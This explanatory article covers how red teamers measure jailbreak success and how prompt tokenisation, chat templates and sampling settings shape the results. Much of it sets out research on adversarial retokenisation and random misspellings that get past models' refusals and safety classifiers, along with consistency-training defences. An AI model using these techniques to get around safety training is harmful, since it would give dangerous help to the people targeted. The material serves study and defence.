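# Tokenisation, context windows and generation settings in language model red teaming

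## What happens between the text a tester types and the answer that comes back?

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave to find and measure its weaknesses. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding one. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and red teamers test how well that training works. They type prompts into a chat window or run scripts that send thousands overnight.

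Red teamers traditionally looked for examples, since one bad answer shows that bad answers are possible. Now they often want numbers as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use such numbers to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a fix has worked.

Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which they obtained an answer judged harmful. They start from a list of harmful requests, send each one to the model (often after rewording or disguising it) and collect the answers. A judge then decides which answers count as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model with written instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function J, which takes an answer and a request and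 returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If each request gets one attempt, the result is a one-shot success rate. If each request gets K attempts and one success is enough, the result is a best-of-K success rate, which some papers call "Top-1".

The model may refuse to help, which is the answer a tester hopes not to get. Most jailbreaking studies, which examine ways to get past a model's safety training, treat refusal as the same thing as safety, though researchers increasingly question this. "Refusal" can also refer to two different events. Usually the model writes the refusal itself, as it writes any other answer, but some services also run safety classifiers, programs that check an exchange and can stop it. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude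 Mythos 5.1*, a guide for software developers, when the classifiers decline a request, the response includes the stop reason "refusal" and a category, and the developer's code can then pass the request to a different model. A tester who looks only at the final text could therefore attribute the answer to the wrong model.

The steps between prompt and answer are the same for harmful and harmless requests, so a harmless one is enough to follow them: *Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?*

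### From text to tokens

The model operates on tokens rather than letters or words. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, with its own number. A program called the tokeniser converts text into tokens and back, using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common English words and punctuation marks usually have a token each, so the question about the moon probably comes to ten tokens. A rare surname as long as "bigger" might take three or four.

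Tokenisers use parts of words because a vocabulary of whole words has no entry for a new name, a typing error or a long German compound. Single characters cover everything, but they make the sequence very long, which takes more computing time. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) offers a compromise by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression method from 1994. The program writes every word of a training text as a row of characters with a mark at the end. It counts all neighbouring pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The designer has to choose only the number of merges.

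The toy training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e–s appears in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. Two other pairs also reach nine, and the program takes whichever came first. In the table of the first five merges, a dot stands for the end of a word.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
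| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The tokeniser can also split a word that the training text does not contain, such as "lowest". The word starts as six letters and an end mark. The program then applies its merges in the order it learned them, which leaves two tokens, "low" and "est·". The word "lower" did appear in the training text, but too rarely for the program to learn a merge for its ending, so it becomes four tokens: "low", "e", "r" and the end mark. This vocabulary has 16 entries, the 11 starting symbols plus one for each merge. Real vocabularies are much larger. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports 100,277 entries for GPT-4 and 151,665 for Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. Many current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text.

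Because the merges come from counts in the training text, a tokeniser uses fewer tokens for text that resembles its training text than for other text. This is the main reason the same text has different lengths in different systems. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens in one collection of English news with seven current tokenisers. Six produced 52,000 to 54,000 tokens, and the seventh, which Anthropic's generation-5 Claude models share, produced 84,000.

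The differences between languages are larger still. The French translation of the same news took 31% to 58% more tokens than the English, depending on the tokeniser. Part of the increase is length, since the French text had 18% more characters. The rest comes from tokenisers splitting French into shorter pieces, which took 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens per character as English. To measure the effect of training text, Serval built tokenisers that differed only in how much of that text was French. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the training text contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Hindi took 1.34 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser and 4.56 times as many with Alibaba's Qwen3. For Marathi, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* gives a ratio of 5.04 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 3.00 with DeepSeek-V3's.

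A better mix of training text would not remove all of the gaps between languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenisers for 97 languages, and the gaps persisted even with the same amount of data, the same vocabulary size and comparable content. The gaps shrank when the tokeniser could merge across spaces, which Sennrich and colleagues' method does not allow.

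An ordinary tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, called the canonical tokenisation, but any text that is more than very short has other valid splits. The word "sun" could also enter the model as "s" and "un", or as three separate letters, and each version decodes to the same word. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) point out in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. Swapping one valid split for another is called retokenisation, and it can change whether a model refuses.

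### The chat template and the context window

The model only continues a sequence of tokens, and nothing in the question's ten tokens shows that they came from a user who expects a reply. The chat template is a fixed format that adds this information, using special tokens to mark which text comes from the system, the user and the model. Special tokens are vocabulary entries that stand for structure, such as the start of a turn or the end of a message, instead of ordinary text.

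A typical template puts one marker before the question to open the user's turn, one after it to close that turn, and then a third to open the model's turn. Hugging Face, whose software runs many open models, warns in its guide *Chat templates* that without the third marker a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering. Templates are also not interchangeable. The guide describes two chat models, both built on the base model Mistral-7B, that use different markers and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

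Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of instructions on how the model should behave, before the user's turn. A user of a finished product normally doesn't see it, and it can be many times longer than the question.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The window usually covers the answer as well as the input, and Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it that way. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Since the limit is in tokens, the amount of text that fits depends on the tokeniser and the language. By Serval's count, 128,000 tokens of French hold the same content as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English. With GPT-4's tokeniser, a window of 128,000 tokens would hold about a fifth as much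 Marathi as English. When the input is too long, some services return an error and other software drops part of it (truncation).

### From tokens to probabilities

The model now has a sequence of perhaps fifteen or twenty tokens and has to produce the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out the calculation. The model's layers turn each position in the sequence into a list of numbers. The list at the last position, h, matters most here, because a mechanism called attention has mixed into it information from all the earlier positions. For each token i in the vocabulary the model also holds a list of numbers wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, both fixed in training. The raw score of token i is the dot product of the two lists plus the constant:

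$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A high score means that the token fits well after this particular text. Researchers call these scores logits. There is one for every entry in the vocabulary, so a model with 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 scores at each step. The scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

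The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the tester or the provider sets. Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, which gives the highest-scoring token more of the probability, while a large T narrows the gaps.

Suppose that only four tokens could begin the answer about the moon and the sun: "The", "Sun", "It" and "Moon". Give them the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which Hydari and Iqbal use for a toy example of their own. The probabilities are then:

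| First token | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| "Sun" | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| "It" | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| "Moon" | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature. Raising the temperature increases the chance of "Moon", the start of a wrong answer, from roughly one in a thousand to nearly one in twelve, without any change in the model.

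### Choosing one token

A separate procedure, the decoder, uses the probabilities to pick the next token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, here "The". Testers usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats 0 as a special case and skips the random draw.

Otherwise the decoder samples by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and drawing a random number. At temperature 1.0, "The" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and "Sun" the stretch from there to 0.839, so a draw of 0.71 gives "Sun". A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed therefore gives the same draws, and the same answer if the probabilities are also identical, which a hosted service does not guarantee.

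Plain sampling leaves every token in the vocabulary some chance, including tens of thousands that make no sense at that point. Most software can therefore discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest so that they again add up to 1. The common rules differ in where they put the cut:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only "The" and "Sun" remain at temperature 1.0, with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24.
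- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "The" and "Sun" reach only 0.839, so "It" stays in and "Moon" goes.
- **Min-p** keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as probable as the leader. With a fraction of 0.1 the floor is 0.064, and again only "Moon" falls below it.

The probability floor in min-p sampling rises and falls with the probability of the most likely token. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the floor is 0.08 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.8. When many continuations are plausible and that token has a probability of only 0.05, the floor drops to 0.005 and far more tokens remain eligible.

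La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that the result of top-p and min-p also depends on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cut. Few people would think to record this order. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.5, if the temperature comes first, "The" and "Sun" together reach 0.956 and "It" drops out. If the cut comes first, it uses the probabilities at temperature 1.0, and "It" stays in. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, makes the cut first by default. Top-k gives the same set either way, because temperature never changes the ranking.

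### Repeating until something stops it

The decoder adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the model repeats the whole calculation with that token included. If the decoder drew "Sun", the model next scores the tokens that could follow "Sun", and the answer can no longer begin with "The". Small differences early on can therefore lead to quite different texts. With a harmful request, one candidate at an early step may begin a refusal and another may begin a helpful answer. If the second has a probability of 0.05, the decoder will pick it in about one draw in twenty.

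Generation ends when the decoder picks a special token that marks the end of the message, or when the answer reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the tester allows. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its programming interface, describes this limit as an absolute maximum, and the model may stop earlier. The model does not plan a shorter answer to fit the limit, so an answer that is still running when it reaches the limit breaks off, and the judge gets a fragment. Models that write out reasoning before they reply can use up a low limit on the reasoning and leave the tester with no visible answer. On Claude models, for example, Anthropic counts thinking tokens towards the same limit.

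None of this is likely to matter for the question about the moon. The tokeniser turns the numbers back into text, and the tester reads that the sun is bigger.

### The configuration as part of the system tested

Chouldechova and colleagues write the whole process as

$$R = L(P; \varphi)$$

where P is the prompt, L is the system under test, R is the response and φ is the configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt, the chat template, the temperature, the sampling rule and the output limit. For the example, φ might be: no system prompt, the template that came with the model, temperature 1.0, top-p at 0.9 and at most 128 tokens. The seed is a different kind of thing, since it selects one answer from the range that φ makes possible.

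An attack success rate applies to a model under a particular configuration, φ. Two testers who use the same model with different system prompts or temperatures are measuring different systems, so their rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of their attacks. Some attacks work by changing φ while leaving the prompt alone, and studies of those attacks test the configuration itself. In most other studies, the tester has to keep φ fixed.

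Keeping the temperature fixed is harder than it sounds, partly because software fills in any setting the tester leaves out. When La Rosa looked up default temperatures in July 2026, the default was 0.6 in the settings file of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the references for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, so "default temperature" in a write-up could mean any of these.

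On some hosted models, the tester cannot choose the sampling settings. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, requests must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it out, and the model does not support top-k. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, so the tester knows the setting had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores all three settings for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A tester who asks for temperature 0 there still gets an answer and may wrongly record it as greedy decoding.

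## Why can the same text be refused under one tokenisation and answered under another?

A model that refuses a harmful request in its usual tokens may answer the same request when it is split into different tokens, even though every letter stays the same. This happens because models learn to understand unusual splits much better than they learn to refuse harmful requests split that way.

### One text, many token sequences

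*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the word "penguin" as an example. The tokeniser of Meta's open model Llama 3 splits it into "p" and "enguin". The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together decode to the same word, as do seven single-letter tokens.

For any string x, the valid tokenisations are all the token sequences that decode to it:

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t : \mathrm{decode}(t) = x \,\}$$

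The canonical tokenisation, written $t_c$, is one member of this set. "Penguin" has six gaps between its letters, and each gap may or may not be cut, which gives 2⁶ = 64 conceivable splits. The true number is lower because a split is valid only if the vocabulary contains every piece. Each extra letter adds another gap, so longer texts have many more alternatives.

Wolf and colleagues describe how far a tokenisation is from the canonical one by its depth, the number of tokens it adds:

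$$d(t) = |t| - |t_c|$$

Splitting "penguin" into seven single letters instead of the canonical "p" and "enguin" gives a depth of 7 − 2 = 5. Depth is a rough measure, because "peng" and "uin" have a depth of 0 even though they share no token with the canonical version. Geh and colleagues instead count the token insertions needed to get from one sequence to the other, which puts these two versions at a distance of 2.

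### Models understand most of the alternatives

Models can often still understand a prompt that has been split into unusual tokens, even though they train almost entirely on canonical text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the prompts at random into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. With one character per token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. An unusual split can also improve performance. Llama's tokeniser groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as commas do in written numbers, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

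Models probably learn this ability from ordinary text, because tokenisers already break rare words into fragments that a model has to learn to assemble. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked this during the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers also published intermediate versions. They compared the model's internal state at the end of a prompt under canonical and random tokenisations. During training, the difference shrank in the earlier layers but never disappeared, and it grew in the last layer.

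A model can understand a strangely tokenised prompt without answering it fluently. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced words such as "Yoou" and "haviin" when the prompt was split into single characters. Models answered fluently after instruction tuning, which trains them on requests paired with answers. The researchers attribute this to models treating unusual tokens as misspellings. On this account, a base model continues in the misspelled style, while a chat model has learned that an answer need not copy the style of the question.

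Tests in English alone make models look more robust to retokenisation than they are across languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random retokenisation, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its usual accuracy on ordinary tasks, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The drop was larger in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into small pieces. The evidence on refusals that Ghosh and Jyothi cite is all in English, so the effect on safety may be a different size in other languages.

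### Most single splits do little, and a few do a lot

Averages over whole benchmarks hide which splits matter. Wolf and colleagues therefore studied the smallest possible change, which replaces one canonical token with two and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. They measured how well the base version of OLMo-2-7B could then predict a fixed continuation, the target:

$$f(t) = -\log P(\text{target} \mid t)$$

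A higher value means the model assigns the target a lower probability. The value is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, so a rise of Δ nats divides the target's probability by $e^{\Delta}$.

The researchers tried all 526 available splits in twenty harmless sentences. The median change was +0.11 nats, which lowers the target's probability by about 10%, but 39.2% of the splits made the target more likely. Cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" had the largest effect, adding 4.02 nats and making the target about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that lowered the probability, the tenth with the largest effects accounted for a third of the total effect.

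These splits are hard to predict. In a statistical model of the changes, the sentence alone explained 18% of the variance. Adding seven features of the split, such as the token's length, its rarity and the position of the cut, raised that to only 21%.

The effect of deeper retokenisation also varies. In sixteen of the sentences, the researchers made 50 random series of up to 20 splits each. The target became less likely as splits were added in every sentence, but at very different rates. A trend common to all the sentences explained 36% of the variance, differences between sentences 43%, and the choice of splits within a sentence the remaining 21%. In nine sentences each further split had a larger effect than the last, while in four the effect per split shrank.

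Two prompts with the same number of added tokens may change a model's behaviour by very different amounts, so a tester who reports only that number leaves out much of what determined the result.

### Refusal weakens while much of the meaning survives

Geh and colleagues measured both comprehension and refusal against distance from the canonical tokenisation. To test comprehension, they wrote a 15-question quiz and sampled 128 tokenisations at each distance. The accuracy of three small open models declined gradually as the distance grew. Because the quiz is so small, this overall trend is more reliable than any single accuracy value.

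They then did the same with a harmful request. The canonical version tended to get the least compliant answers, and random tokenisations farther from it tended to get more compliant ones. With Llama 3, compliance rose and then fell again at long distances, perhaps because the model understood the request less well. Tokenisations chosen to defeat the refusal worked better than random ones. On AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, they raised Llama 3's average score from 0.023 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means a fully relevant harmful answer. Retokenised requests also got past separate safety classifiers more often.

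Wolf and colleagues repeated the attack on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 200 AdvBench requests. The model gave no unsafe answers with canonical tokens, but it gave one in 22.8% of attempts with random tokenisations that added 21 to 40 tokens. The attack success rate was 40.0% with adversarially chosen tokenisations and greedy decoding.

That 0.400 is probably too high, because the judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, marks some harmless answers as unsafe. The researchers read 56 answers that it had marked unsafe and found that 39 were harmful. The others included refusals and answers to a different question. These 56 answers came from an earlier round of the experiment, which had put the success rate at 0.565. The software in that round left a newline out of the chat template and did not open the model's turn before generating. Correcting the template alone changed the rate by more than many defences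 do.

Wolf and colleagues used probes to find out what happens inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that detects one kind of information in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The researchers trained a refusal probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts and a topic probe to sort harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. They trained both probes only on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 harmful prompts that were not in the training data.

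| Tokenisation of the prompt | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, same depth as the attack | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Adversarial | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 0.35. Random splitting damages both kinds of information. The adversarial tokenisations then lower the refusal probe's score much further, until it labels 68% of the harmful prompts as harmless, but they do no further damage to the topic information. A useful attack has to preserve enough topic information for the model to give a harmful answer to the request.

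A low probe score could just mean that the model had stored the same information in a form the probe cannot find. A second experiment gives better evidence that the refusal signal is missing. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts and added it to the model's activations as it answered the 80 retokenised requests on which the attack had worked. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and 5% of the answers remained unsafe. A random change of the same size left 92.5% unsafe. This suggests that the model can still refuse under attack, but the retokenised prompt doesn't trigger the refusal. Adding the signal is not a practical defence, because in a related test it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

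Geh and colleagues suggest that refusal is more fragile than understanding because models learn it from much less data. Pretraining covers enough text for understanding to extend to many tokenisations. Safety training comes later, and nearly all of its data is canonically tokenised, so refusal may not extend as far. They also suggest that a full solution might require safety training during pretraining, but neither group has tested that.

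A model that firmly refuses a request under the canonical tokenisation may still answer it under another. In the round before the template correction, Wolf and colleagues checked whether how strongly the model refused the canonical request predicted which requests the attack would break. It predicted no better than guessing, scoring 0.485 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

### Why it matters which text a trainer retokenises

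One obvious remedy is to train the model on retokenised text as well. During training, the model reads the prompt and has to predict the continuation. Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenising the continuation has a drawback that retokenising the prompt does not.

Training tries to minimise the loss, the average of −log P for the tokens that the model should have predicted. The probability of a particular token sequence t is the probability of its text x times the probability of that split given the text:

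$$-\log P(t) = -\log P(x) - \log P(t \mid x)$$

The loss therefore has one part for predicting the text and another for predicting the split. If the trainer always uses canonical tokens, each text is split in only one way. The model can learn to give that split a probability of 1, and because log 1 = 0, the second part of the loss falls to zero.

Suppose instead that the trainer splits the continuation at random, using "p" and "enguin" half the time and "peng" and "uin" the other half. No model can know the outcome of a coin toss in advance. The best it can do is give each version a probability of one half, which costs log 2, or about 0.69 nats, every time the word appears, however well the model knows the text. In general, if q is the rule by which the trainer draws splits, the extra cost is at least the entropy H of that rule, which measures how unpredictable it is:

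$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(T)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))]$$

The model can reach this minimum only by imitating the random splitting, so it learns to write in unusual tokens. Wolf and colleagues saw this with StochasTok, which randomly splits tokens in both prompts and answers. At one strong setting, 92% of the tokens the model wrote differed from the canonical tokenisation. When they retokenised only the prompts, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

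Now let the trainer split the prompt Z at random and keep the continuation X canonical. The loss counts only the continuation, so the model never has to predict the random splits. Nor do the splits contain any hint about what comes next, because the trainer draws them by looking at the prompt alone. Once the model knows the text of the prompt, knowing its tokens adds nothing. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same as in ordinary training:

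$$\min \mathbb{E}[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid t^Z)] = H(X \mid Z)$$

Here $t^Z$ is the tokenisation of the prompt, and H(X | Z) is the remaining uncertainty about the continuation given the prompt's text. A model reaches the minimum when it gives the continuation its true probability under every tokenisation used in training. Ordinary training requires this only for the canonical tokenisation and does not constrain the model's behaviour on the others.

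The proof shows that, for the best possible model, robustness to retokenisation does not conflict with good predictions. A short round of extra training could still harm a real model's abilities.

### Training a model to behave the same way under every split

Wolf and colleagues turn this result into a defence that they call consistency training. They start with two copies of the model and freeze one as a reference. The reference receives a prompt in canonical tokens, and the other copy, the student, receives the same prompt in other tokens. Training penalises the student for any difference from the reference. The method needs no safety labels or human-written example answers, because the student only has to extend its existing behaviour on canonical prompts to other tokenisations.

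For each prompt, the researchers drew eight random tokenisations, which on average made the prompt 3.62 times as long in tokens. The student trained on the two where it differed most from the reference, together with the canonical version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}\right)$$

The term $d_0$ is the difference on the canonical prompt and preserves the student's normal behaviour. The terms $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the two largest differences among the eight.

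They tried several measures of difference. Cross-entropy measures how well the student predicts the tokens of the reference's answer. KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for every possible next token differ from the reference's. Representation matching compares the student's and reference's activations at the end of the prompt, in every layer, without using the answer.

The training on OLMo-2-7B used 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful. In the table, attack success was measured with greedy decoding on 200 harmful requests that were not in the training set, using a new attack against each trained model. "Safe prompts refused" was measured on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, compared with the model before this training, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K)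 and following instructions (IFEval).

| Extra training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.065 | 0.597 | 0.823 | 0.682 |
| Consistency on canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.102 | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.067 |
| Ready-made answers, retokenised prompts | 0.020 | 0.235 | −0.058 | −0.128 | −0.185 |
| Consistency, cross-entropy | 0.030 | 0.085 | −0.006 | −0.064 | −0.059 |
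| Consistency, KL | 0.020 | 0.068 | −0.039 | −0.033 | −0.046 |
| Consistency, representation matching | 0.038 | 0.064 | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.124 |

All three kinds of consistency training cut attack success by roughly a factor of ten or more. The differences between them mean little, since attack success ranged from 0.010 to 0.080 across three runs of representation matching that differed only in random seed. Training on ready-made answers blocked the attack just as well but reduced accuracy more. The refusal signal also returned to its original location, since the original refusal probe, without retraining, scored 0.921 under attack on the KL model and 0.984 on the representation-matching model.

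The defence needs both harmless and harmful prompts in its training set. With harmless prompts alone, the KL version left attack success at 0.315, even though training removed about three quarters of the last-layer distance between the model's activations for retokenised harmful prompts and the canonical ones. The refusal probe scored only 0.333 under attack, hardly better than before. A model can represent two versions of a request in nearly the same way and still refuse only one of them. A model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

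The random splits also have to break the text into many more tokens. When they made prompts just 1.28 times as long, KL training reduced attack success only to 0.165, compared with 0.020 in the main experiment.

Smaller models lost more capability for the same protection. Attack success on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.320 to 0.005 with KL and 0.015 with representation matching, and on gemma-3-4b from 0.385 to 0.095 and 0.040. But representation matching lowered Llama's MMLU score by 29 percentage points and gemma's GSM8K score, originally 74.5%, by 54. A developer would not ship a defence that removes most of a model's mathematical ability. A version of representation matching that also matched activations along the answer did far less damage to both models.

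It would be more useful if training on retokenised prompts also protected against other attacks. The researchers tested this with BEAST, which adds a machine-chosen string to the end of a request and leaves the tokenisation canonical:

| BEAST attack success, greedy decoding | No extra training | Consistency, KL | Consistency, representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
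| gemma-3-4b | 0.465 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.655 | 0.816 | 0.455 |

KL training made two of the three models easier to attack in this way. Representation matching helped on all three, but part of gemma's apparent safety came from the model no longer producing sensible text. Under this attack, 41% of its answers were degenerate, for example a single token repeated over and over. The researchers counted such answers as harmless, and without that rule the rate of harmful answers would have been 0.640.

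*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives contrary evidence from a different problem, training a model to respond to a prompt the same way whether or not a frustrating conversation surrounds it. Matching the model's outputs raised the refusal rate on 179 harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87, although ordinary instruction tuning alone reached 0.65. Matching internal activations lowered the rate to between 0.34 and 0.39. The better choice seems to depend on the model and on the kind of change it should learn to ignore.

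### Spelling mistakes have a similar effect

A misspelled word also produces unusual tokens, because the vocabulary has no single entry for it. If models treat retokenised text as misspelled text, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, spelling mistakes should weaken refusals too.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found that random changes to a harmful request can get past a model's refusal. They took 450 harmful requests and made 25 random variations of each, for example by changing or deleting about 5% of the characters. With greedy decoding, the variations raised success rates by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, though some of the gain comes from having 25 tries. Changes scattered through a request usually worked better than a random string inserted in one place, sometimes more than twice as well. The researchers suggested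 that this is because scattered changes disturb more of the original tokens, but did not test this.

Wolf and colleagues tested this by replacing eight random characters in each of their 200 harmful requests and passing the result through the ordinary tokeniser. The share of unsafe answers from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct rose from 0 to 19.5%, with one attempt per request and no search for effective changes. When they gave the same misspelled requests to the models that had gone through consistency training, at most 1% of answers were unsafe, even though those models had never trained on deliberate misspellings. Protection against one kind of change carried over to the other, which is good evidence that the two have a common cause.

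The training set mattered here as well. After consistency training on harmless prompts alone, 26.5% of answers were unsafe, more than with no extra training. The protected models refused misspelled everyday instructions no more often than the untrained model, so their result did not come from refusing everything that contained mistakes. However, the KL model refused about 6 percentage points more of the misspelled XSTest questions.

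Jain and colleagues found that, as OLMo-2-7B was trained, the internal disturbances caused by typing errors and by retokenisation changed in much the same way. Both shrank in the earlier layers and grew in the last.

Misspelling a prompt is a less clean experiment than retokenising it. Retokenisation leaves the text exactly as it was, while eight wrong characters can change a word or make a short request hard to read. Misspelled prompts may matter more in practice, though, because anyone can type one. A tester who corrects the typing errors in a set of prompts also changes the test.

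### Who can choose the tokens?

Most people who use a language model cannot choose the tokens it receives, because they type text and the provider's tokeniser turns it into the canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues note that adversarial tokenisation is impossible against a closed model that accepts only text.

People who hold a model's weights, however, can run the model on their own computers, where the tokeniser is a separate program, and give it any sequence of token numbers they like. This is possible with every open-weight model, including all those in the experiments above.

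Some hosted services fall in between, because their programming interfaces accept token numbers in place of text. OpenAI's completions interface does, but the only models listed for it are old: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. Fireworks AI and Cerebras, which host open models, also document interfaces that take a prompt as an array of tokens. Such an interface is enough for a basic test because, as Wolf and colleagues point out, random retokenisation requires no access to the model's probabilities. A tester should check that the service passes the tokens on unchanged, because if it converted them to text and back, the model would in effect receive the canonical version.

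Converting incoming tokens to text and back is also the simplest defence, because the model then always receives the canonical tokens. The conversion loses a little information, since different tokens sometimes decode to the same text. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such pairs of tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. A provider can instead accept only text, but some developers need to work with tokens directly, for example to fine-tune a model. Neither measure protects a model whose weights are public, since whoever runs it can skip either one.

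A model can also receive unusual tokens without anyone intending an attack. Ghosh and Jyothi describe developers who replace or prune a tokeniser after pretraining, often to handle a new language more efficiently. The model then receives the same text split in ways it did not see in pretraining. Red teamers who test the adapted model with plain text may be testing the effect of retokenisation without knowing it, and they cannot assume that it will still refuse what the original model refused.

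## What is added to, changed in or cut from the input before the model reads it?

A red-teaming report usually prints the prompt the tester typed, but the model received something longer, shorter or slightly different. Software wraps the prompt in markers and may put instructions in front of it. Some tokenisers rewrite characters, and some programs drop part of a long conversation without warning. Each of these changes can affect whether the model refuses.

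### One short question as the model receives it

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the chat template of Dream-7B, an open model. Suppose a tester sends this model the question about the moon and the sun and nothing else. If every marker, common word, punctuation mark and line break takes one token, the model receives 29 tokens:

| Position | Tokens | Who supplied them |
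|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | a marker that opens a turn, "system", a line break | template |
| 4–9 | "You", "are", "a", "helpful", "assistant", "." | template |
| 10–11 | a marker that closes the turn, a line break | template |
| 12–14 | a marker that opens a turn, "user", a line break | template |
| 15–24 | "Which", "is", "bigger", ",", "the", "moon", "or", "the", "sun", "?" | tester |
| 25–26 | a marker that closes the turn, a line break | template |
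| 27–29 | a marker that opens a turn, "assistant", a line break | template |

The tester typed ten of these tokens. The first eleven form a system message that the tester neither wrote nor saw. The template for LLaDA-8B, another model in the same paper, adds markers but no system message. A study that tested both models "without a system prompt" would still have given one to Dream.

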